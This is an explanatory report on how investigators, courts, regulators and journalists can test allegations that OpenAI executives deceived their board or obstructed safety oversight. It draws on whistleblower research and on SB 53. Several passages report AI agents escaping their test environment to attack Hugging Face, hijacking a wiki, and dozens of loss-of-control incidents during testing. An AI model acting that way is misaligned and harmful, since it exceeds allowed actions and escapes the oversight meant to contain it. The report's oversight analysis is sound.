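# How outside investigators can verify allegations that AI executives deceived others or obstructed safety oversight

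## The allegations, the investigators and the terms they use

An allegation of deception against AI executives is a claim that the people running a company that builds advanced AI misled someone with a right to accurate information. An allegation of obstruction is a claim that they kept a board, regulator or safety reviewer from doing its work. Since 2023, former directors, former colleagues and a state attorney general have made such claims about OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, or its chief executive, Sam Altman. In testimony in May 2026, Altman denied that he is dishonest.

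Such claims are hard to check from outside because the people who know whether a safety review took place are often the ones accused of hiding that it did not. They hold the minutes and messages, and most of the witnesses work for them. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said under oath that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. To test her account, an outsider would need to know what the lawyers told Altman, but the company could withhold that under legal privilege, the rule that lets it keep communications with its lawyers from outsiders.

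The public usually has even less information. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI companies alone decide what outsiders learn about safety incidents. In one case, OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) hijacked a German wiki site. OpenAI reportedly knew for months and disclosed the incident only after independent researchers made it public. The company has conceded that it needs clearer disclosure standards.

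### How an AI developer arranges oversight

Most large companies divide risk management roughly according to the Three Lines Model, which Schuett (2023) applied to AI in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. The teams that build and ship products are mainly responsible for their risks. Specialists in areas such as security and compliance support and challenge those teams. Internal auditors take no part in operations and report directly to the board of directors rather than to senior management. Outside auditors and supervisory authorities add a further check. Schuett argued that leading AI developers needed internal auditors partly to give boards a more accurate picture of the risk and partly to give whistleblowers someone to go to. He also warned that senior management can capture the auditors.

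An AI developer typically has a board, a committee of directors for safety, staff who review models before release, and outside evaluators who test models by agreement with the company. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, is one such evaluator. When OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, Altman sat on it with three other directors, Fortune (2024) reported, so the chief executive was helping to oversee his own management. By September OpenAI had re-formed the committee without him, led by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI also has a Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council. Former staff addressed an open letter to all three bodies in October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

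Each of these bodies relies on information from people closer to the work. A director who meets management a few times a year sees a slide reporting a test but cannot see whether engineers ran it. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until late 2023, alleged that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes "on multiple occasions", as Silicon UK reported. If she is right, the directors could have been diligent and still have been wrong about how the safeguards were working.

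### Deception, and to whom

Five elements make up deception. Statutes word them differently, and some leave one out.

- There was a statement, or an omission that made other statements misleading.
- The statement was false, or the omission left a false picture, at the time.
- The speaker had knowledge, meaning that he or she knew or believed then that the picture was false. Without knowledge there is only an error, though it may be a careless one.
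- The fact had materiality: the truth could have changed what the recipient decided.
- The recipient was entitled to the truth, by law, by contract or by holding an office such as a directorship.

Who was allegedly deceived affects nearly every part of an investigation, starting with what the investigator has to prove. A board has a strong claim to candour from the chief executive it appoints. In *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, Hetzner (2024) reports that Toner said on a podcast in 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented events and in some cases lied outright, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter. OpenAI did not respond to Hetzner's request for comment. The ChatGPT example is an omission, so an investigator has to establish whether the board was entitled to advance notice of a product release and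 whether the omission was material, meaning that notice would have led the directors to act. To prove her charge of lying, an investigator needs a specific statement, the date Altman made it, and evidence of what he knew that day.

Knowingly lying to a US federal agency about something material is a crime, even when the speaker is not under oath. Investors can sue under securities law over a false statement or omission that a reasonable investor would have thought important. The public relies mainly on consumer-protection law. Colleagues have the weakest legal claim, since no general law forbids one executive to mislead another. But a lie to a colleague who must approve a model's release can defeat that safeguard as surely as a lie to the board. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, confirmed in court that he had written a memo to the board in 2023 describing a "consistent pattern of lying"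 by Sam Altman and saying that Altman set executives against one another. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that testimony and Altman's answer, which the title quotes.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how, in practice, some elements can be present without others. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, sued in November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but did not follow its own policies. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he also alleges that the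 company admitted to his office more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

The gap between 80 and 27 would prove deception only if several other things were true. Both counts must use the same definition of an incident. OpenAI must have led people to believe the 27 were a complete count, or have had a duty to publish the rest. Someone at the company must also have known about the others when it published the lower figure. What OpenAI knew about the main event, the attack, is already disputed. Bonta himself says OpenAI maintains that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. If that is true, OpenAI's monitoring was poor, but it could not have been concealing the attack while it was happening.

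Bonta may not need to prove knowledge. He is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, and courts applying its ban on fraudulent practices ask whether a practice was likely to deceive the public, regardless of what the company intended. The suit names two OpenAI entities as defendants and no executives, so the state could win without anyone establishing that a particular person lied. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

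Accusations of deception often come with complaints about broken promises. Hetzner reported that Jan Leike, who jointly led an OpenAI team working on the control of highly capable AI, left in May 2024 saying it had become clear that management had no intention of giving his team the resources it had promised. A promise is deceptive only if the person making it did not mean to keep it at the time. An executive who sincerely promised computing resources in July and moved the budget elsewhere in October has broken a commitment, which may be serious, but has not lied. Budget papers from the period of the promise would be better evidence of intent than anyone's later recollection.

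The other is plain disagreement about risk. Leike also said he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities. An executive who reads the same test results as the safety staff but thinks the model is safe enough to release may be reckless or right. Telling the board that the safety staff agreed would be deception.

### Obstruction of oversight

Obstruction of oversight means acts that stop a board, regulator or safety reviewer from learning or doing what its role requires. It can happen without deception, as when a company openly refuses to hand over a document. An executive's lie to a regulator may obstruct very little if the regulator already has the true figures.

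The most common form of obstruction is withholding evidence, which includes answering a broad question with a narrow selection of papers. California Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence, at the end of September 2026 (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Seven weeks later he accused the company of obstructing his investigations. He alleged that it had refused to describe "the full universe of incidents" it knew of and had sent only public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026). Pusateri said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so.

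The same documents could fit either a routine legal dispute or obstruction. Companies regularly object that a subpoena is too broad, or redact material they consider privileged, and lawyers then negotiate for months. This delay becomes obstruction when the objection is a pretext, or when the company withholds material after a judge has ordered it produced. For a criminal charge, prosecutors generally also have to show a corrupt purpose.

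Executives can also obstruct oversight by bypassing a required review of a model, destroying evidence, or punishing people who report problems. Retaliation is especially hard to judge from outside because the employer nearly always gives another reason. For example, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 deny mishandling sensitive information, while the company says it did not dismiss them for raising concerns. Exit agreements can silence people less visibly. Until 2024, OpenAI's agreements included a clause under which staff who disparaged the company could lose equity they had already earned. Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's equity, and that "I did not know this was happening and I should have". His denial that he knew does not settle whether the clause kept people silent.

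### The investigators

An outside investigator is anyone who examines an allegation without reporting to the executives it concerns. The main types differ in whom they report to and in the question they are meant to settle.

| Investigator | Answers to | Meant to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Special committee with a law firm | The full board; the law firm answers to the committee | What the company should do about an executive |
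| Regulator or prosecutor | The government and the courts; elected attorneys general also to voters | Whether someone broke the law, and whether to bring a case |
| Civil court | The law, through appeal courts | Whether a claimant has proved a legal claim, and the remedy |
| Legislature | Voters | Whether laws or public agencies need to change |
| Outside technical team | Its own organisation, on terms agreed with the company | What the AI systems did, and whether the company's account fits |
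| Journalist | An editor and, under libel law, the courts | Whether the evidence is good enough to publish |

A special committee is a group of directors that the board puts in charge of a matter in which other directors or executives have a stake. It may be independent of the chief executive while the company still pays its lawyers and decides what to publish. A self-review is an investigation in which the company under examination controls the scope, staff, payment or publication. An outside investigator's inquiry can therefore also be a self-review, and several have been.

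The technical inquiry into the Hugging Face attack is an example. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises examining how the agents had behaved. OpenAI asked them to look only at events between July 7 and July 13, according to Fortune (2026). The team wrote its own conclusions and stated that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to them. So the company controlled the scope and, by the team's account, interfered little with the content. The date limit was not obstruction, since the team had no right to any access beyond what OpenAI offered. METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents,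 with the ability to run the models and analyse training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### Standards of proof and kinds of finding

A standard of proof is how sure a decision-maker must be before finding against someone. US civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true (the "preponderance of the evidence"). For some claims they require "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard with no agreed percentage. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. A board has no fixed standard, and can remove a chief executive because the directors no longer trust what they are told. A plaintiff can file a lawsuit before having proof. Bonta's complaint rests on "information and belief", a phrase plaintiffs use for allegations they think the evidence will support.

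The same evidence can therefore be enough to fire someone and win a civil case, but not enough for a criminal conviction. Even a civil verdict is weaker proof than it sounds, because juries usually apply the standard of proof to each element separately. Suppose a juror is 80% sure of each of four independent elements. Each one easily meets the civil standard, but the chance that all four are true is only 0.8⁴, or about 41%. In real cases the elements tend to be true or false together, so the chance is higher.

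An outcome short of condemnation is not necessarily an acquittal, though readers often take it as one. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's brief removal in November 2023. According to the summary OpenAI published, the firm found that the earlier board acted within its broad discretion in dismissing him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Both findings concern what the directors were free or obliged to do. Such findings could be correct even if an executive had misled the board, as long as the directors had some choice about how to respond.

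"Not proved" means that the evidence fell short of the standard. The allegation may be false, or the messages that would have supported it may be privileged or gone. Sometimes a court never decides whether an allegation is true. Toner, Murati and Sutskever all gave evidence in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI and Altman, which ended in May 2026 when the jury found that Musk had filed after the three-year deadline. The jurors did not rule on the merits of his complaint that OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit structure, according to Fortune (2026), so their verdict is not evidence for or against Altman's candour with his board.

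A finding that the alleged conduct "did not happen" needs its own evidence. If the allegation is that executives skipped a safety review, an investigator can reject it after finding the review itself, dated before the release, and reviewers who remember doing it. If the investigator finds no record of either a review or a decision to skip one, the finding should be "not proved".

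## Reports from insiders and what research says about them

How many allegations outsiders get to test depends heavily on whether employees talk. An investigator who does not suspect that executives skipped a safety review will not think to ask for its minutes. Someone who worked on the model can tell the investigator that it was skipped, when, and who was present, and can sometimes provide a copy of the paperwork. Most research on how often employees report wrongdoing, and what happens to their reports, concerns accounting fraud, health-care billing and company hotlines rather than AI.

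### How much detection depends on insiders

In the standard study, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who had exposed 216 alleged frauds at US companies with more than $750 million in assets. The cases came to light between 1996 and 2004. Of those exposed by someone other than management, employees exposed about 17%, journalists and industry regulators about 13% each, auditors about 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about 7%.

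Employees exposed a larger share of frauds where they stood to gain from reporting them. In health care, where an employee can often sue on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act and keep part of what the government recovers, employees exposed about 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

These percentages cover only detected frauds. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024), by the same economists, estimates how many go undetected. It uses the collapse of the auditing firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, which forced its clients to hire new auditors who had strong reason to examine the old accounts. Suppose a share F of all companies commit fraud, whoever audits them, and each fraud normally has a chance d of being detected. Among ordinary companies, the share exposed is F × d. If the extra scrutiny caught every fraud at Andersen's former clients, the share exposed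 among them is F. Dividing the first share by the second gives d, which came out at about one third. On that estimate, two in three frauds go undetected, and about 10% of large US public companies are committing securities fraud in any given year.

The method fails if Andersen's clients were more dishonest than other companies, though Dyck and his colleagues present evidence against this. If the new auditors missed some frauds, the true detection rate is lower than a third.

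Neither result carries over directly to AI. False financial accounts tend to come to light when the company runs out of cash, and short sellers can make a lot of money by spotting the problem early. A false report of a safety test may never come to light unless the model does visible harm. Exposing deception therefore probably depends more on insiders at AI developers than it does in financial fraud, but nobody has measured this.

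*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) is the most relevant study written with AI in mind. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers and used interviews and press reports to fill in 58 fields for each. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, and roughly 80% of those insiders were mid-level employees or executives. At least 90% of the whole sample understood the general scope of the wrongdoing. But lists of notable whistleblowers leave out people whom everyone ignored, people who kept quiet and most people who were wrong, so the sample shows what a successful whistleblower tends to look like but can't be used to estimate how often reports are true.

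### What companies do with reports

Half of the 30 whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation, but by their last report at least 83% had gone outside it. An investigator who hears from someone at that stage will often find an earlier internal complaint, which can show what managers knew and when.

Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied such complaints in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), using records from about a thousand US public companies. The records came from NAVEX, which runs hotlines for other companies. Companies whose hotlines received more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and government fines. An increase of one standard deviation in reporting was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and about 20% less paid in settlements over three years.

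A hotline that receives few reports is therefore weak evidence that a company is behaving well. But the study does not establish that hotlines prevent lawsuits. Managers who want to hear bad news may both attract more reports and break fewer laws, and the records cannot separate the effect of such managers from any effect of the hotline.

For *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School tested whether the hotlines work by trying to report misconduct to nearly 250 companies. At about one in five, he met an obstacle, such as a disconnected telephone line or a wrong email address. His test could measure whether a report got in and how the company first responded, but not whether anyone would have investigated honestly, because there was no real misconduct to find.

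The usual measure of how reports turn out is the substantiation rate, the share that an organisation's own inquiry finds supported. The median was 46% in NAVEX's 2025 benchmark, which covers reports from 2024. Companies upheld complaints of retaliation much less often.

The 46% figure is the share of reports that were upheld, which can differ from the share that are true because the company under suspicion decides which ones to uphold. If a share p of reports are true, and the company upholds a share s of the true ones and a share f of the false ones, the substantiation rate is ps + (1 − p)f. If f is 5% and s is 95%, a rate of 46% means that about 46% of reports are true. If the company upholds only 60% of the true ones and f is still 5%, the same rate means that about 75% are true. The rate is especially hard to interpret for reports about a chief executive, since the staff who investigate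 them usually work for that person.

### Retaliation and rewards

Estimates of how often employers punish whistleblowers are high, and they vary with which whistleblowers researchers count. Beri and Baker found retaliation in 57–67% of their cases, including unjust dismissal in 20–30%. These figures are ranges because some cases had missing information. Of the employees Dyck and his colleagues could name, 82% alleged that they had been fired, had quit under duress or had lost responsibilities. In a 2020 survey of American workers by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a US association, 79% of those who had reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation, up from 44% in its 2017 survey. The way the survey was done may explain as much of this increase as employers' behavior does.

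None of these figures is based on a tribunal's findings. Famous whistleblowers may have suffered more than obscure ones, and an employee can sincerely mistake an ordinary dismissal for revenge. Still, fear of retaliation affects what an investigator hears. In at least 43% of Beri and Baker's cases, it was a deterrent even for people who went on to report.

Governments can offset the risk with money. The SEC pays informants 10–30% of the penalties that result from their tips. In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos tested whether such rewards attract bad reports. They used court rulings that made False Claims Act suits more rewarding in some parts of the United States than in others. Where the incentives rose, employees filed more suits, the government joined a larger share of them, and a larger share settled. If the money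 had mainly attracted opportunists, both shares should have fallen. Settlement is an imperfect sign that an allegation is true, though, because a company may pay to end a weak case.

Laboratory experiments give researchers more control but are less realistic. In *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo found that rewards made participants more likely to report a law-breaking manager and did not substantially weaken their other motives. In *Whistleblower Protection* (2020), Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider found some support for the sceptics, as some participants made false claims to get protection from dismissal when it was easy to obtain.

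The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 people. These figures reveal little about the tips' accuracy, since awards come years after tips and two individuals sent more than 14,000 of that year's total. But the volume does make staffing important, and Beri and Baker cite an estimate that only 30 to 50 employees sift the SEC's tips. They also argue that the number of false tips matters less than how often false tips succeed, because a company that expects punishment whether or not it complies has less reason to comply.

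### Sorting a report

Triage is the early work of deciding whether a report deserves a full investigation and what evidence to secure first. Investigators start by asking how the source knows each claim in the report. Mira Murati, for example, knew first-hand what Sam Altman told her about the legal team's view of a new model, but only the lawyers knew first-hand what that view was. An investigator who treated her whole account as first-hand would skip interviewing the lawyers, who could say whether Altman had described their view accurately.

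An original email with its routing data is stronger evidence than a screenshot, and a screenshot is stronger than a recollection. The source may not need to take any documents, because a precise description ("the review is in the release folder, and two people signed it in March") is enough for someone with legal powers to demand the file. Copying documents in bulk gives the company a legally defensible reason to dismiss the source. If some of the material is a lawyer's advice to the company, a careful investigator stops reading and passes it to a separate lawyer, because using privileged papers can taint the rest of the inquiry.

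A source's motive is more useful for deciding what to check than for deciding whether to believe the source. In Beri and Baker's sample, at least 87% of whistleblowers had apparently moral reasons, but at least a third also held a grudge, and between 20% and 33% had been complicit. These were people whose reports succeeded, so a source with a grudge can still be right. But investigators have reason to look for omissions, because a source who lost a promotion to the accused may leave out facts that help the accused, and a source who took part in the alleged misconduct may play down their own role.

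The investigator can then write down what should exist if the report is true and what should exist if it is false. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a report well suited to this test. In a letter to OpenAI dated 29 October, House Democrats repeated a *New York Times* report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives had reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If that is right, there should be messages or calendar entries from before July, and colleagues who heard about the exchange at the time. Such a warning would show that executives knew about a weakness in the monitoring, but not that they knew of the attack as it happened.

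The lawmakers also said that OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter had not mentioned these warnings. Whether the omission misled them depends on what they had asked and whether whoever drafted the reply knew about the warnings.

Corroboration helps only if it is independent. Suppose a report is as likely to be true as false, and each witness's account is three times as likely if the report is true. Two independent witnesses raise the odds to nine to one, or 90%. If the second witness is only repeating the first, the odds stay at three to one, or 75%. This problem affects the best-known allegations about Altman. Ilya Sutskever wrote the 2023 memo accusing him of lying, but testified in a 2025 deposition that screenshots in it had come from Murati, so on those points the two are closer to one source than two.

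Protecting the source limits all of this work. If six people attended a meeting, quoting one remark from it to the company may reveal who talked. Investigators therefore request a wide range of documents that includes the one they need, and avoid contacting a source on a work device. Of the 30 whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied, only four are known to have sought anonymity. All four obtained it, but two later lost it. Some sources prefer to be named because retaliation against a public figure is easier to spot.

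Self-deleting messages protect a source from a search but also destroy evidence that could later support the source's account. Half of the 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers in a study that Beri and Baker cite reported stress-related health problems, so it is worth taking a written statement early, while the source is calm and memory is fresh.

Investigators cannot always finish this sequence before acting on a report. The wrongdoing was still going on in 80% of the 30 cases, and where its end date was known, it had typically lasted about three years. An investigator who learns of a continuing practice may be able to watch it as it happens instead of reconstructing it afterward, provided nobody alerts the people involved.

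### Legal protection for AI staff

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main US law written for these employees. It protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents at companies that train the largest models. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Their employer may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to stop them.

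The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. A catastrophic risk here means a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). The second ground matters more for allegations of deception, because SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An employee who reports such a statement therefore need not show that a catastrophe is likely.

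SB 53 also requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. Developers don't have to share a report with an officer or director whom it accuses of wrongdoing. This exception is sensible, but a report accusing the chief executive can still go to a general counsel whose job and bonus depend on the chief executive.

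An employee who sues must show that the protected report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. This test favours employees, but it applies only if the original report went to someone on the statutory list. According to Nolan, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, said that California whistleblower law in general protects disclosures to the government or inside the company, but not to private third parties or the press. Bullock thinks disclosures to outside AI safety groups probably should not be protected.

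Staff at AI companies can report concerns to the EU's AI Office, the European Commission unit that supervises the most capable general-purpose models. In November 2025 it opened an encrypted channel that accepts anonymous reports and allows follow-up questions. Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has also covered breaches of the AI Act. Under the directive, an employer who dismisses a whistleblower must prove that the report was not the reason, and in narrow circumstances a whistleblower may go public, such as when the authorities have failed to act. An engineer in San Francisco can use the channel, but European employment protections may not cover a Californian contract.

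The United States had no comparable federal law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley had introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical language as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Act would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to national security, public health or public safety, even if nobody had broken a law. It would cover reports made inside and outside the company, and the amendment would also protect contractors. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for such laws, say the Act would also stop companies from forcing whistleblower disputes into private arbitration.

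Much of the pressure for legislation comes from OpenAI's exit agreements. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that the signatories called the company reckless but gave few details. The letter is evidence that staff felt unable to speak, but an investigator can test very little in it about what they would have said.

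The following month, *The Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements made staff give up federal whistleblower awards and seek permission before contacting regulators. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

Kokotajlo's equity also shows how hard it would be to design an effective award scheme here. SB 53 offers no awards and caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Even if it gave informants 30% of the penalty, the top of the SEC's range, an informant would receive at most $300,000 per violation.

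### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

The clearest recent test of these protections began on 1 October 2026, when *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's own investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for the outside investigators from METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes Wang as a programme manager on the safety team.

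OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired mishandled sensitive information. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that the company posted on 9 October that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not describe the violations. The company told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct. In a statement for NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), it said that all three had broken policy more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI also gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for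 raising concerns".

Press reports have added details that OpenAI has not publicly confirmed. Nolan relayed a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) describes a suspected leak of model designs to an outside expert. According to Constantin, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, was one of the three outsiders OpenAI had let in to examine the Hugging Face attack. The researchers therefore had a legitimate reason for at least some contact with him, though not necessarily on every subject or through every app.

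The three researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside it, and each describes a different reason given at the time:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally and with no details, that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni says he heard in his exit call that the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He had been working on commitments between companies to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring, and the researchers' joint letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.
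- Wang says the reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department had not done so. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, adds that, by her account, she opened the email accidentally and reported it within minutes.

In the letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, which they published on 8 October, they also denied leaking to *The Information*, a technology news site, concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify cutting back METR's access. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluators. Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual".

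Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, stresses that OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord committing companies to outside evaluation only two days before the dismissals. The timing is awkward for OpenAI but proves little. When a company lets evaluators in, more of its staff talk to them, so genuine breaches become more likely, and so does resentment among managers at what staff say. OpenAI's vagueness is equally hard to interpret, because an employer would avoid specifics whether it was using a pretext or its lawyers expected a lawsuit.

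Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent OpenAI eleven sets of questions on 29 October and requested answers by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared and with whom, why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. The company's answers would help, but an investigator with access could settle more from the following evidence.

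- The rules as they stood in September, and Korbak's written instructions for dealing with METR and Redwood. If the instructions allowed what he sent, the stated breach disappears.
- The messages themselves, including any copies on Greenblatt's devices. Where messages have deleted themselves, the time and length of the chats may survive, but nobody should assume what they contained.
- The opening memo of OpenAI's internal investigation, with its date, its author and the event that prompted it. An inquiry that began with a security alert favours OpenAI's account. One that began after an executive complained about a researcher's opinions favours theirs.
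- Email server logs and IT tickets for Wang. These should show when she asked to lose access, which messages she opened, and how quickly she reported it.
- The treatment of other employees who used disappearing messages with outsiders or opened the wrong inbox. A warning for them and dismissal for these three would need explaining.
- Drafts and messages among the people who decided on the dismissals. They may contain reasons that differ from those the researchers heard or the public read.

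Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher may have broken a rule that managers normally ignore, and managers may have enforced it because they disliked the researcher's work with outsiders. SB 53's test is designed for such mixed motives, but the researchers would first have to show that they made a report the law protects. METR and Redwood are not on the law's list of recipients, though concerns that the three researchers raised with managers might qualify if they met the law's standard. A court could therefore rule against the researchers without deciding whether OpenAI's reasons were honest.

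Two earlier departures led to similar disputes. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, as saying of a memo about the company's security, "I got an official HR warning for sharing the memo with the board". If true, that would be direct evidence of obstruction, since the board is the body meant to hear such concerns. OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure. In January 2026, the company dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. It said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies, and not because of her objections. In each case, an investigator would learn more from the personnel file than from the public argument.

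### Warnings about risk

Two other departures in autumn 2026 attracted as much attention but involved different allegations. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went viral as a warning of existential risk. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026), Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. NPR reports that the attack on Hugging Face contributed to Coxon's decision to resign.

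David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) reports that he called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied, according to the same article, that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed.

As reported, neither man accused a named executive of making a false statement. "Not acting responsibly" is a judgement about risk. A broken culture could include hiding results from the board, or it could mean long hours and impatience with caution. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to the September debate by publicly calling for the industry to slow down.

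An investigator should still want to speak to Robinson. As the person in charge of writing safety reports, he probably knows which test results went into them, who asked for changes and what earlier drafts said. It would be useful to ask him about specific sentences in those reports. If he said they were accurate, that would weaken the suspicion that the reports were deceptive, without weakening his criticism of the culture.

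## Turning an accusation into claims that can be tested

When OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, it said he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Investigators can't check this claim against records because the announcement didn't identify a statement by Altman, a date or a subject. The next day, Fortune (2023) reported, chief operating officer Brad Lightcap told staff in a memo that the removal was due to a "breakdown in communication", not malfeasance or safety practices. Both descriptions could fit the same events. To choose between them, an investigator has to find out what Altman told particular people and when.

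### From "he lied" to a list of claims

An investigator can begin by restating each incident as a claim that could turn out to be false. For an allegation of lying, this means giving specifics for each element of deception: the speaker's exact words, when and to whom they were said, what was true at the time, what others had already told the speaker, and what the recipient would have done if told the truth.

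A reported incident from GPT-4's development shows how much can depend on exact wording. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an extract from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman told the board in winter 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model. Helen Toner, then a director, later learned that the committee had approved only one. Gizmodo, relaying a *New Yorker* investigation, gives a different version of what seems to be the same incident. In that version, Altman assured the board that a safety panel had approved GPT-4 itself, and a director discovered the misrepresentation by asking for the paperwork.

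If Altman named three enhancements, investigators could quickly prove him wrong using the committee's records. If he said something closer to "GPT-4 has been through safety", he may have been talking loosely about the model as a whole. Board minutes or a director's notes from the meeting might show which he said.

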